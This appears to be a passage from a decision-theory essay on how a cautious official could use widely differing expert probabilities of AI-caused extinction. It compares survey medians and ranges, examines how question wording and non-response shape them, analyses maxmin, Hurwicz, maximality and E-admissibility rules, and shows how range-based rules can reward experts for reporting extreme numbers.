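The low answers are hard to tell apart on a percentage scale. For example, 0.0001% and 0.38% both round to 0%, although the second is 3,800 times as large. A logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the probability by ten, separates them. The table shows some of the answers on both scales, treating the percentage scale as a ruler one metre long.

| Probability | Whose | Distance from zero on the ruler | Power of ten |
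|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | Median superforecaster, extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.001 mm | −6.0 |
| 0.02% | Median AI expert, extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.2 mm | −3.7 |
| 0.38% | Median superforecaster, extinction from AI by 2100 | 3.8 mm | −2.4 |
| 3% | Median AI expert, extinction from AI by 2100 | 30 mm | −1.5 |
| 25% | Median AI safety leader | 250 mm | −0.6 |
| 70% | 95th percentile of AI researchers | 700 mm | −0.2 |

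The choice of scale can even reverse the answer to whether two groups are getting closer.

| Extinction from AI by | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Difference in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.07 | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 8 |

The two groups' estimates are nearly equal for 2030 and differ most for 2100 when compared in percentage points, but they differ most for 2030 when compared as ratios. The same pattern holds among individual answers. The AI experts' figures for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude, while most of their figures for 2100 fell within three.

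The appropriate scale depends on what the official wants to know. Expected utility is linear in probability, so in the earlier shelter example, where the shelter is worth building if the probability of extinction is above about 8%, all the superforecasters' medians lead to the same choice. For a cheap precaution that is worth taking at one in 100,000, the medians for 2030 and 2050 lead to different choices. Differences at the low end also affect how much evidence it would take to change an expert's mind. An expert who assigns 0.38% would reach 50% after evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 260, but an expert who assigns 0.0001% would need a ratio of about a million. A survey that reports only whole percentages can't distinguish these two experts.

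### Adding one public figure

Public figures' estimates span almost as wide a range as the surveys'. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next ten years, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, wrote that the chance was above 10% over the next decade, as quoted in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

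Other estimates are much higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an interview in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time limit. It also cites a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

At the other end, the philosopher David Thorstad, a sceptic about existential risk from AI, put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million, when pressed for a number in 2021.

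If all these people are estimating the probability of the same event, adding Hinton, Hubinger, Irving or Williams to the 59 safety leaders would leave the hull at 5% to 95%, because their figures are already inside it. Adding Thorstad would reduce the lower bound from 5% to 0.00002%, a factor of 250,000, so an official could no longer say that all the experts put the risk at 5% or more. The mean would fall only from 34.1% to 33.5%. None of these people would change the hull of the 2023 survey, which already includes answers of 0% and 100%.

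Some public positions can't be included in a hull without guessing a probability. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, calls the death of everyone "the most likely outcome" in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. This could mean 51% or 99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has declined to give a number but has said that extinction from AI is less likely than extinction by an asteroid. Leaving both men out narrows the range at both ends, but including them requires the analyst to set the bounds herself.

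### Are the answers about one event?

The answers compared so far are probabilities of different events. Tournament participants estimated the probability of extinction by 2100, while the safety leaders estimated the probability of extinction or disempowerment before 2100. AI Impacts' general question had no time limit, and Hinton's estimate covered a decade. The official can compare the experts' probabilities only if they are for the same event.

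Pooling estimates of extinction with estimates of "extinction or disempowerment" can make the range too wide or too narrow. Suppose one expert gives extinction 10% and the wider event 40%, while a second gives them 5% and 8%. The hull for extinction runs from 5% to 10%, and the hull for the wider event from 8% to 40%. If the first expert answers only the wider question and the second only the narrower one, the pooled range is 5% to 40%, which is wider than either hull. If they answer the other way round, the range is 8% to 10%, and the experts seem to nearly agree even though their estimates for the wider event differ by a factor of five.

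An expert's probabilities for extinction and permanent disempowerment can differ greatly. One of the 59 safety leaders put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Others disagreed about what counts as disempowerment, and some would exclude a future in which humans deliberately hand over control to AI successors that share their values.

Other surveys ask about very different harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They judged that, if current practice continues, 18 of the 24 have a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The examples of catastrophic outcomes were more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. Estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel show how much the threshold matters. Its median expert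 gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050, but 1% or 5%, depending on AI progress, to a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by then.

A coherent person's answer to one question limits her answer to another. If she gives extinction within a decade a 10% probability, she must give extinction by 2100 at least 10%. If she gives extinction or disempowerment 25%, she must give extinction at most 25%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods uses this reasoning to infer at least 5% for all time from a median of 5% for the next 100 years.

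If the official wants a range for extinction by 2100 and uses only such inferences, each of the 59 leaders' answers becomes an upper limit on that person's probability of extinction. The lower probability of 5% no longer holds, because someone who gives the wider event 5% could give extinction 0%. Hinton's and Hubinger's figures become lower limits, which are consistent with anything from 10% to 100%. The range for the combined group is therefore 0% to 100%.

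She must add assumptions to get a narrower range. One common assumption is a constant annual risk, which turns 10% in a decade into about 54% by 2100. But if the danger is concentrated in the period when AI first surpasses humans, the figure could stay close to 10%. The superforecasters evidently don't assume a constant risk. If they did, their median of 0.0001% by 2030 would imply only about 0.001% by 2100, and their actual median for 2100 is more than 300 times that.

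Conditional forecasts need even more care. Williams's 70% applies only if there is no regulation or slowdown. If he thought that condition 30% likely and put the risk at 10% otherwise, his overall probability would be 28%. He might equally think the condition 90% likely, which would make it 64%. Someone who enters 70% into the hull is treating his estimate for the worst scenario as his overall probability.

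### The wording of the question

AI Impacts assigned its questions at random, which allows a cleaner test of wording because the groups that received each version should differ only by chance. One question asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, and another asked about the same outcomes caused by humans' inability to control AI. The second event is a case of the first, so no coherent person can give it a higher probability. Yet the group asked about loss of control had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for the general question, and a mean 3.2 points higher. The difference between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a cause seems to make the outcome easier to imagine.

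Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the last. The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, lower than the 16.2% for the general question, even though this question takes the arrival of very capable AI for granted. Respondents probably gave bad outcomes a lower probability because they also had to leave room for good ones. Only about one respondent in ten gave extremely bad outcomes 25% or more.

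The format of the answer has the largest effect. In their work on the tournament, Karger and colleagues asked members of the public about existential risk. The median answer was a few percent when people were asked for a percentage, but about one in 30 million when they were asked for odds and given examples of very unlikely events for comparison. Grace and colleagues call this difference of nearly six orders of magnitude an extreme example of a framing effect. They think expertise and quantitative training may make the effect smaller for AI researchers. They also note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, so more reflection would probably not lower the figures drastically.

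A member of the institute's staff, commenting on the announcement, also expected the tournament's participants to be less affected than the public. A critic replied that the effect on experts could be much smaller than six orders of magnitude and still change their estimates a thousandfold. The critic's argument is stronger for the hull, because a tenfold change in the low answers hardly affects a survey's median but changes the lower probability tenfold.

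The medians of 5% and 10% are round numbers that people often choose when they have only a rough idea. AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses the concern that someone who writes 5% may mean something like 0.01%. If so, respondents' actual estimates would be much lower than the published ones, and the published range would start too high if it didn't already include 0.

### People who did not give a number

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted did not take part. Across versions of the question, 41% to 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of at least 10%. The share among everyone contacted could be as low as 6% if all the non-respondents would have answered below 10%, or as high as 93% if they would all have answered at least 10%. Neither extreme is plausible, and AI Impacts has evidence that the bias is modest. The invitation didn't mention extinction,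 and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%.

This evidence matters a great deal for the percentiles but not for the hull, since no reply from the remaining 85% could widen a range that already runs from 0% to 100%. Non-response would matter for the hull of a panel like the 59 safety leaders, where a reply from a single sceptic who ignored the invitation could have brought the lower probability below 5%.

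The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries about the risk that AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the risk between 60% and 80%. Others thought it was low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group gave no probability, saying that too little is known to make an estimate.

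The third group poses a problem for the rule. If the official leaves them out, the people who share her doubts about single numbers have no influence on the hull. If she enters their view as the range from 0 to 1, as for Nau's expert who admits that she has no idea, the bounds widen to 0 and 1 whatever the others said. On average, 96% of the AI Impacts respondents who saw a question answered it. Some of them may have shared the third group's doubts and written down a number because they were asked for one.

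## What does a cautious decision-maker do with very wide bounds?

An official who knows only that the probability of a catastrophe lies between 0.001% and 50% can reach opposite decisions with the same cautious rule. Her range is similar to the published ranges after an analyst removes the most extreme answers. If she uses maxmin expected utility, which focuses on the worst case, her decision can depend on whether she considers the worst case for the world or the worst case for what her spending achieves.

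### Two worst cases for one measure

Suppose a future without the catastrophe is worth V, a future with it is worth 0, and the catastrophe has probability p. The government can pay c for a measure that cuts p by a fraction r. The expected total value is then

- without the measure: (1 − p)·V
- with the measure: (1 − p + rp)·V − c.

Both amounts fall as p rises, so both are lowest at the upper probability, p⁺. An official who applies maxmin to total value therefore funds the measure when

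r·p⁺·V > c.

Alternatively, she can apply maxmin to the difference the measure makes, which is r·p·V − c. Doing nothing makes a difference of 0. The difference grows with p, because a measure against a remote danger achieves little, so it is smallest at the lower probability, p⁻. She now funds the measure only when

r·p⁻·V > c.

Let r be 1% and c be 0.1% of V. The table gives the results as shares of V.

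| | Total without the measure | Total with the measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.001% | 99.999% | 99.899% | −0.09999% |
| p = 50% | 50% | 50.4% | +0.4% |

The measure raises the worst-case total value from 50% to 50.4% of V, so an official who compares total values funds it. An official who looks at the difference the measure makes sees a possible loss of almost its whole cost and refuses. The measure breaks even at p = c/(rV), or 10%, so only experts whose probabilities are above 10% would fund it. The decision depends on the highest expert's probability if the official compares totals, and on the lowest expert's if the official looks at the difference.

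Under both framings, the decision-maker funds the measure if it costs less than 0.00001% of V and refuses if it costs more than 0.5% of V. The framings conflict at every cost in between. These two thresholds differ by a factor of 50,000, which is the ratio of the upper probability to the lower one, so each outlier who widens the range of probabilities also widens the range of costs over which the framings conflict.

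The Hurwicz rule reduces the conflict. With weight α on the worst case, an official who looks at total value acts as if p were αp⁺ + (1 − α)p⁻, and one who looks at the difference acts as if p were αp⁻ + (1 − α)p⁺. In the example, the first probability exceeds 10% when α is above about 0.2, and the second does when α is below about 0.8, so a moderately cautious official funds the measure under either framing. At α = 0.5 she acts as if p were 25%, the midpoint between the two most extreme reports, which may be far from what most of the panel believes.

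### Total value or the difference one makes?

Many donors prefer proven health charities over work on extinction risk because the payoff of that work is so uncertain. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, reply that this reasoning concerns uncertainty about the donor's own contribution. The probability of extinction is already extremely ambiguous before anyone donates, and they see no particular reason to think that efforts to reduce it make the overall future more ambiguous.

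They also show that aversion to ambiguity about one's own contribution can defeat its purpose when several people act on it. Two women each choose one of Ellsberg's two urns, known or unknown, and bet on a ball drawn from it. One wins if the ball from her chosen urn is black, and the other wins if it is red. A win saves 10 lives on the known urn and, say, 10.5 on the unknown urn. If their priors put black between 40% and 60%, under maxmin a bet on the unknown urn is worth 4.2 lives and a bet on the known urn is worth 5, so both choose the known urn and together save 10 lives. If both had chosen the unknown urn, exactly one would have won, saving 10.5 lives for certain.

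Funders of work on catastrophic risk could fall into the same trap. Suppose all experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 10% but disagree about its cause. Their estimates for a pandemic range from 1% to 9%, and war accounts for the rest. One foundation can cut the pandemic risk by a tenth, and another can do the same for war, each at a cost of 0.2% of V. Each foundation's worst case is a loss of 0.1% of V, so a foundation that applies maxmin to the difference it makes will refuse. Yet every expert expects the two measures together to gain 0.6% of V. Foundations that apply maxmin to total value instead can escape the trap, since each will fund its measure if it expects the other to do so.

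Judging options by the difference they make also requires a baseline. Greaves and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that "doing nothing" is well defined, but this is doubtful for a government that already runs programmes. In the example with bounds of 0.001% and 50%, the official would refuse to start the measure because it might waste 0.1% of V. If an earlier government had already started it, and cancelling now would recover the full cost, she would also refuse to cancel it, because cancelling saves 0.1% of V but loses 0.5% if the most worried expert is right. So she keeps whatever policy she inherited, even though the experts and costs are the same. An official who looks at total value funds the measure in both situations.

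Greaves and colleagues conclude only that a preference of this sort cannot come purely from wanting the world to be better. They allow that people may want to make a difference because it gives their own lives meaning, but that is a poor reason for a government. A minister might say instead that she answers to the public for what her programmes achieve, but the public also has to live with the catastrophe if it comes.

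Buchak's *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023) seems to reach the opposite result. In her example, a disaster such as nuclear war has a utility of −100 and an ordinary future has a utility of 0. A steady programme, such as distributing malaria nets, reliably adds 1 unit of expected utility. Existential insurance, her term for programmes such as a campaign against nuclear weapons, lowers the probability of the disaster by about one percentage point. This is also worth about 1 unit, but the exact size of the reduction is uncertain, so anyone averse to ambiguity prefers the steady programme.

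In this example, only the size of the cut is uncertain. Suppose the probability of the disaster is also uncertain, with bounds of 2% and 18%, and the campaign reduces it by a tenth of its value. The cut then ranges from 0.2 to 1.8 points, still centred on one. The worst total is −17 with the steady programme and −16.2 with the campaign, so maxmin over total value favours the campaign. Similarly, Buchak notes that an ambiguity-averse donor choosing whether to split donations between charities may give everything to one charity if it hedges against ambiguity already in the world.

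Buchak also separates aversion to ambiguity from aversion to risk. Risk aversion, in her sense, means giving bad outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known. Her risk-averse donor prefers existential insurance to the steady programme because insurance helps in the worst states. "Cautious" can therefore refer to either aversion, and a donor with both may prefer either option.

### Measures that may fail or backfire

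So far the experts have agreed about how well the measure works. If they don't, let pᵢ be expert i's probability of catastrophe without the measure and qᵢ her probability with it. Maxmin over total value then funds the measure when

(highest pᵢ − highest qᵢ)·V > c.

The two maxima can come from different people. Suppose an expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 60% and thinks the measure useless joins the earlier panel. The worst total is now 40% of V without the measure and 39.9% with it, so the official refuses to fund it. She funded it before this expert joined, when the upper probability was 50%. The more alarming forecast leads her to spend less because she now plans for a case in which spending doesn't help. In a large survey, a respondent who puts the probability near 100% and thinks nothing can be done would have the same effect on almost any costly measure.

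Experts usually disagree both about whether a danger is real and about whether a given measure would prevent it. Considering each disagreement alone shows when maxmin over total value favours prevention. If experts agree that the measure would work and disagree only about whether the danger is real, the measure removes the ambiguity and maxmin favours it. If they agree that the catastrophe is coming and disagree only about whether the measure would stop it, the measure introduces ambiguity, and maxmin rejects it if at least one expert thinks it useless. In this second case, applying maxmin to the difference the measure makes gives the same result, because all the experts agree on how bad the future would be without it.

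Some safety measures may increase the risk of catastrophe. Suppose two experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 10%, and a laboratory is deciding whether to publish research on the danger. One expert thinks publishing would lower the probability to 8%, and the other thinks publishing would raise it to 12%. Maxmin over total value recommends withholding the research, since the worst-case probability is 10% if the laboratory withholds it and 12% if it publishes. Maxmin over the difference from normal practice recommends keeping to that practice, whether it is publishing or withholding, because switching could raise the probability by two percentage points.

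With drastic measures, both ends of the range can matter. For example, an emergency technology might prevent 90% of catastrophes but cause one in 20% of the futures that would otherwise have been safe. If p is the probability of catastrophe without the technology, the probability with it is 0.1p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 − 0.1p.

| | Without the technology | With the technology |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.001% | 0.001% | 20% |
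| p = 50% | 50% | 15% |

Under maxmin over total value, the official compares the 50% in the first column with the 20% in the second and chooses the technology. The expert with the lowest estimate thinks this multiplies the danger by 20,000. Everyone who puts p below about 18%, which could be nearly the whole panel, thinks it increases the danger. The rule can therefore lead the official to accept a large risk from the technology in order to reduce the original one.

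### Rules that permit almost everything

Maximality and E-admissibility permit any option that has enough support within the set, rather than letting one extreme expert dictate the choice. When the range is wide, they permit nearly every option. Suppose the government is choosing among seven budgets for reducing a danger, where costs include any benefits it forgoes.

| Option | Cut in p | Cost, as a share of V | Best if p is | E-admissible | Maximality permits |
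|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | below 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Small | 1% | 0.001% | 0.1% to 2.2% | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | 10% | 0.2% | 2.2% to 9% | Yes | Yes |
| Middling | 20% | 1.5% | never | No | Yes |
| Large | 30% | 2% | 9% to 30% | Yes | Yes |
| Very large | 50% | 8% | above 30% | Yes | Yes |
| Wasteful | 10% | 3% | never | No | No |

With bounds of 0.001% and 50%, E-admissibility permits five of the seven options, and maximality permits six. The middling option is never best, since the medium one beats it below 13% and the large one beats it above 5%, but maximality permits it because no single option beats it throughout the range. Under either rule, the official may spend nothing or 8% of V. Maxmin selects a single option, but an extreme one. It selects the very large option if she applies it to total value, and spending nothing if she applies it to the difference her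 spending makes. If the experts had ranged from 3% to 8%, all of these rules would have selected the medium option.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that our ignorance of the distant future has a similar effect on choices between charities. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, with Make-A-Wish, which spends about $7,500 on average to grant a sick child's wish. The evaluator GiveWell estimated that the malaria charity achieves an outcome as good as preventing a young child's death for $757 to $3,197. These figures favor the malaria charity, but the nets may also affect population growth, economic development and the environment, and through them the risk of extinction. Studies disagree about whether saving children makes a population grow or shrink, and either change could be good or bad.

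Tiny changes in extinction risk could outweigh the child's life. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, saving one life is worth as much as cutting the risk by one in 10 quadrillion. If a reasonable set of priors includes a probability function on which bed nets raise the risk by more than that compared with granting wishes, maximality doesn't require the donor to prefer the nets. Mogensen admits that he can't prove a reasonable set must be so wide and relies largely on intuition.

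Mogensen doubts that work aimed directly at preventing extinction does better, even though its purpose is long-term benefit, because nobody has good evidence that such work succeeds and the timescales rule out gathering any. The stricter E-admissibility rule might exclude Make-A-Wish if other charities are available. For example, a donor who thinks bed nets are harmful because they increase the population should presumably fund family planning rather than Make-A-Wish. But Mogensen doubts that a proven intervention exists for every such worry.

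Mogensen claims only that nobody can rule out maximality, not that it is correct, and he is inclined to believe that the usual priorities of effective altruists are right. Others go further. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal cluelessness* argues that he understates how deep our uncertainty is. *Should you go with your best guess?* raises the possibility that we have no reason to think most interventions good, bad or neutral for the far future.

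Permissive rules can also lead to bad sequences of choices. Mogensen describes a problem from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which someone is offered two bets, one after the other. One pays $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the other does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, but if her credence in the claim ranges from below 0.4 to above 0.6, maximality lets her refuse each one. A government could end up with a loss, rather than just a missed gain, if it began building shelters, as the most worried expert would, and abandoned them half-built a year later, as the least worried would. Maximality may permit each step, even though every expert thinks the two together are worse than never having started. To avoid this, the official has to evaluate whole plans, or treat her earlier decisions as commitments.

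### What near-vacuous bounds can still decide

Even with wide bounds, a decision-maker can rule out any option that is worse than another at every probability in the range. The wasteful option in the table costs more than the large one and achieves less, so it is worse whatever the value of p.

Wide bounds also leave many comparisons between similar measures intact. Suppose a government has already set aside a budget for preventing a catastrophe, and one measure would cut the probability by 2% and another by 1% at the same cost. The first is better according to anyone who thinks the catastrophe is possible, so the experts' disagreement about p doesn't affect the choice, provided they agree about the size of the cuts. Wide bounds are therefore less of an obstacle to choosing how to prevent a catastrophe than to choosing how much to spend on preventing it. If an expert's probability is exactly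 0, she considers both measures equally pointless, so maximality no longer excludes the weaker one, but the official can use common sense to break such ties.

Very cheap measures pass every test if the lower probability is above zero. If it is 0.001%, a measure that cuts the danger by 1% is worth adopting even by the least worried expert's estimate, provided it costs less than a ten-millionth of V. An ordinary government programme may cost far less than that if V includes the lives of many future generations. But if one expert says 0, maxmin over the difference rejects every measure that costs anything, however large V is. One survey respondent's choice between 0% and 0.001% can therefore matter more than everyone else's opinions. Measures whose other benefits justify their cost, such as hospital ventilation that also reduces ordinary infections, are worth adopting either way.

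The bounds on effectiveness also differ between dangers. Greaves and colleagues note that evidence constrains estimates of the effectiveness of asteroid defence relatively well, whereas estimates for work on nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI involve much more guesswork. A cautious official may therefore have a definite answer about one danger but not another.

### Is it reasonable to look only at the ends?

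Economists have defended basing decisions on the extremes when experts disagree. Woodward and Bishop (1997), in *How to Decide When Experts Disagree*, argue that a policymaker whose experts disagree widely may be closer to pure uncertainty, where she has no probabilities to work with, than to ordinary risk. They cite Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz's result that rational criteria for pure uncertainty depend on the extremes, not on the midpoint, as analysts usually assume. They apply such criteria to global warming using DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, and connect them with the precautionary principle.

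Athanassoglou and Bosetti summarise a study by Woodward and Bishop with two stylised experts, one who expected moderate damage from warming and one who expected catastrophic damage. Woodward and Bishop concluded that a rational policymaker would maximise the worst-case payoff and follow the emissions path that is best if the pessimist is right. The possibility of learning the true damage later strengthened the case for cutting emissions aggressively from the start.

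This case favours maxmin because there are only two views, both scientifically serious, and cutting emissions helps in the worse case. A panel of a hundred experts can be less favourable. Suppose one says 0.001%, one says 50%, and the other 98 say 5%. The mean is 5.4%, below the 10% at which the earlier measure breaks even. If the 98 say 20% instead, the mean is 20.1%, which is above it. But this change doesn't affect the decision of an official who uses maxmin. In both cases she funds the measure if she looks at total value and refuses if she looks at the difference the measure makes.

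The natural reply is to limit the weights, as Athanassoglou and Bosetti do, partly to guard against outlying opinions. If the official decides that no single expert deserves more than 5% of the weight, her range runs from 4.75% to 7.25% when the 98 say 5%, and from 19% to 21.5% when they say 20%. She then refuses the measure in the first case and funds it in the second, whichever framing she uses. But this reply keeps maxmin by replacing the hull with a narrower set, so it supports the complaint that the hull was too wide.

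*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* makes a related objection to maximality. No sharp line separates plausible probability functions from implausible ones, and the inclusion of outlying functions depends most on where someone happens to draw it. A verdict that rests on those functions is therefore arbitrary. The hull has the same problem, because although the experts' reports determine its boundary, the choice of which experts to ask is arbitrary.

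Mogensen's main objection to maxmin is that it requires everyone to be extremely pessimistic, when rationality at most permits it. The Hurwicz rule allows any degree of pessimism, but it too ignores everything between the bounds. Mogensen also cites Brian Weatherson, who showed that maxmin can violate the plausible principle that if someone would prefer one option to another whether she learned that a claim was true or false, she should prefer it now. In the example of the coin that might match the dam's failure, someone using maxmin prefers the $100 ticket on heads to a sure $30 before the report, but prefers the $30 after either report.

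A defender of maxmin can answer that the official is making sure she can live with the worst case, not predicting it, and that this is sensible when a catastrophe would be irreversible. This answer is persuasive for a moderately priced measure that every expert thinks would help if the danger is real, but much less so for the emergency technology above, which could itself cause an irreversible catastrophe.

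## Do range-based bounds reward experts for reporting extreme numbers?

An expert who knows that the official will act on the ends of the range may gain by reporting a number other than her credence. Whether she gains depends on what she wants and how the official uses the range. Some experts want the official to act on a number close to their own credence, some want a particular policy, and some want attention. Even with the same motive, an expert may do best by reporting honestly under one decision rule and by exaggerating under another.

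### When honesty is the best report

Suppose the official applies maxmin expected utility to total value, and all the experts agree on how well the available measures work. She then acts on the upper probability, which is the highest report. Each expert wants this number to be as close as possible to her own credence p. Let M be the highest of the other experts' reports.

- If p is at least M, an honest report makes the official act on p itself, and the expert cannot do better than that.
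- If p is below M, the official acts on M whenever the expert reports M or less. A report above M moves the official's number further from p.

Honest reporting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it does at least as well as any other report, whatever the other experts do. The same argument, with high and low reversed, applies to an official who uses maxmin on the difference her spending makes and so acts on the lowest report.

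The result is a special case of a theorem in Moulin (1980), *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*. Moulin considers people voting on a point along a line, where each voter has a favourite point and, on either side of it, likes points less the further away they are. A voting rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misstating her favourite. Moulin shows that every strategy-proof rule that is efficient and treats voters equally takes the median of the votes combined with a fixed set of extra ballots, fewer in number than the voters. For n experts, adding n − 1 ballots at 100% makes the median equal the highest report, and adding n − 1 at 0% makes it equal the lowest. Either end of the range, used alone, is therefore as strategy-proof as the ordinary median.

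However, the incentive is weak. An expert whose credence is below M loses nothing by reporting any other number up to M. Experts can also get stuck in a bad outcome. Suppose three experts have credences of 2%, 10% and 30%, and two of them report 90%. The official acts on 90%, which all three think is far too high, but none of them can lower it alone. Yamamura (2008), in *An "Invisible Hand" in Votes*, points out that the median has the same defect, since no single voter can move it if all three name the same point. Núñez and Xefteris (2017), in *Implementation via approval mechanisms*, cite several experiments in which many participants did not report truthfully under strategy-proof rules.

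### Experts who want a different policy

The proof assumes that each expert wants the official to act on the expert's credence. This assumption fails if the expert values safety more than the official does. Take the measure from the previous section, which costs 0.1% of V, the value of a future without the catastrophe, and cuts the probability of catastrophe by 1%. The official funds it if the number she acts on is above 10%. Suppose an expert has a credence of 4% but thinks the loss would be five times as bad as the official does. By the expert's own values, the measure is worth funding at any probability above 2%. If nobody else reports more than 10%, the measure goes unfunded if the expert honestly reports 4%, but is funded if the expert reports 20%.

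Her best report, or preferred number, is 20%, because an official who acts on 5 × 4% makes the same choices about such measures as the expert would make with her own values. Moulin's theorem still applies, but to preferred numbers, so the highest report reflects both what the expert believes and what she cares about. This undermines a way around the impossibility result about experts who differ in both beliefs and values, in which the official asks only for probabilities and supplies the utilities herself. Experts who foresee this can build their own utilities into the probabilities they report.

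If the official acts on the highest report, any one expert can raise that number as far as she likes, but she can lower it only if the highest report is hers, and then only as far as the next one down. Suppose an expert believes the probability is 30% but wants the official to act on 7.5%, because she thinks regulation would cost more than the official recognises. If the highest report among her colleagues is 20%, she cannot get the official to act on anything lower than that. An official who acts on the lowest report has the opposite problem, because a single report near 0% can stop the spending.

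Opponents of a measure can manipulate the decision more effectively if the official also asks experts how well the measure works. In the previous section, the official refused to fund a measure because one expert put the probability of catastrophe at 60% and thought the measure useless. An opponent who privately thinks the danger negligible can get the same result by claiming to hold that expert's view. A supporter could respond by claiming a probability of 70%, but if the opponent claims 100%, no supporter can give a higher number.

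Levi's rule, E-admissibility, gives experts less to gain from exaggerating. An expert who shares the official's utilities can get her favourite option permitted by reporting honestly. She cannot rule out an option that the other experts' reports support, whatever number she gives.

### Weighing the highest report against the lowest

Exaggeration pays even for experts who want nothing more than to see their own credence adopted if the official uses the Hurwicz rule. For a measure whose effectiveness is not in dispute, the official then acts on

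h × (highest report) + (1 − h) × (lowest report),

where h is the weight on the highest report. It equals her caution parameter α if she looks at total value, and 1 − α if she looks at the difference her spending makes.

Suppose h = 0.5 and three experts prefer 2%, 10% and 30%. If all three report honestly, the official acts on 16%, which is too low for the top expert and too high for the other two. If the top expert expects the others to be honest, her best report is 58%, because the average of 58% and 2% is 30%. The bottom expert wants a lower number, so her best response is to report 0%. The top expert then moves to 60%, and the official acts on 30%. The middle expert would also like a lower number, but the lowest report is already 0% and she cannot lower the highest. No expert can now gain by changing only her own report, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

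Yamamura's theorem gives the outcome for any panel. He considers rules that treat voters alike, can produce any result, respond continuously to each vote and never move in the opposite direction to a change in someone's vote. If voters can talk to one another and change their votes together, he proves, strategic voting under such a rule leads to one of Moulin's medians. Its extra ballots are the results that the rule gives when one voter, two voters and so on up to n − 1 report the maximum and all the others report the minimum. Yamamura doesn't discuss the Hurwicz rule. Applying his theorem to it is an original calculation, but a short one. Whenever at least one expert reports 100% and at least one reports 0%, the Hurwicz rule returns h, so all n − 1 extra ballots are at h. The median of the n preferred numbers and n − 1 copies of h is

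median(lowest preferred number, highest preferred number, h).

The table applies this formula to the three experts.

| Weight h on the highest report | Official's number if all are honest | Official's number in equilibrium | Range of reports in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 2% to 30% |
| 50% | 16% | 30% | 0% to 60% |
| 20% | 7.6% | 20% | 0% to 100% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 5% | 0% to 100% |
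| 1% | 2.3% | 2% | 1% to 100% |
| 0% | 2% | 2% | 2% to 30% |

If some preferred numbers are above h and others are below it, the bounds are vacuous, because the reports run from 0% to 100% in every Nash equilibrium, whether or not the experts talk. If the official's number were above h, the lowest report would have to be above 0%, and the expert with the lowest preferred number could gain by undercutting it. If the official's number were below h, the highest report would have to be below 100%, and the expert with the highest preferred number could gain by exceeding it. So the official acts on exactly h. Each of these two experts would still gain by widening the range if her end were short of 0% or 100%, so the reports must span the full range. The official therefore acts on her own caution parameter, or one minus it, and learns from the panel only that it had experts on both sides of h.

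Communication between the experts matters when all their preferred numbers are on the same side of h. With h = 0.5, the 10% and 30% experts might both report 80% while the third reports 0%. The official then acts on 40%. Neither of the two can lower that number alone, but if they talked, they would both lower their reports.

An official who foresees this exaggeration can get the same number without it. She announces that she will act on h if it lies inside the reported range, and otherwise on the end of the range nearest to h. This is one of Moulin's rules, so no expert can do better than by reporting her preferred number. With h = 0.5, the three experts report 2%, 10% and 30%, the official acts on 30%, and the ends of the published range are numbers that experts actually believe. But this is no longer the Hurwicz rule, and the experts in the middle still have no influence.

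In a large survey, strategic reports may not widen the bounds much. The 2023 survey of AI researchers already has answers of 0% and 100%, so an official who applied the Hurwicz rule to it would get a probability of h even if every respondent was honest. Exaggeration does the most damage in a small panel whose honest answers would give a range narrow enough to be useful.

### Averages, medians and several thresholds

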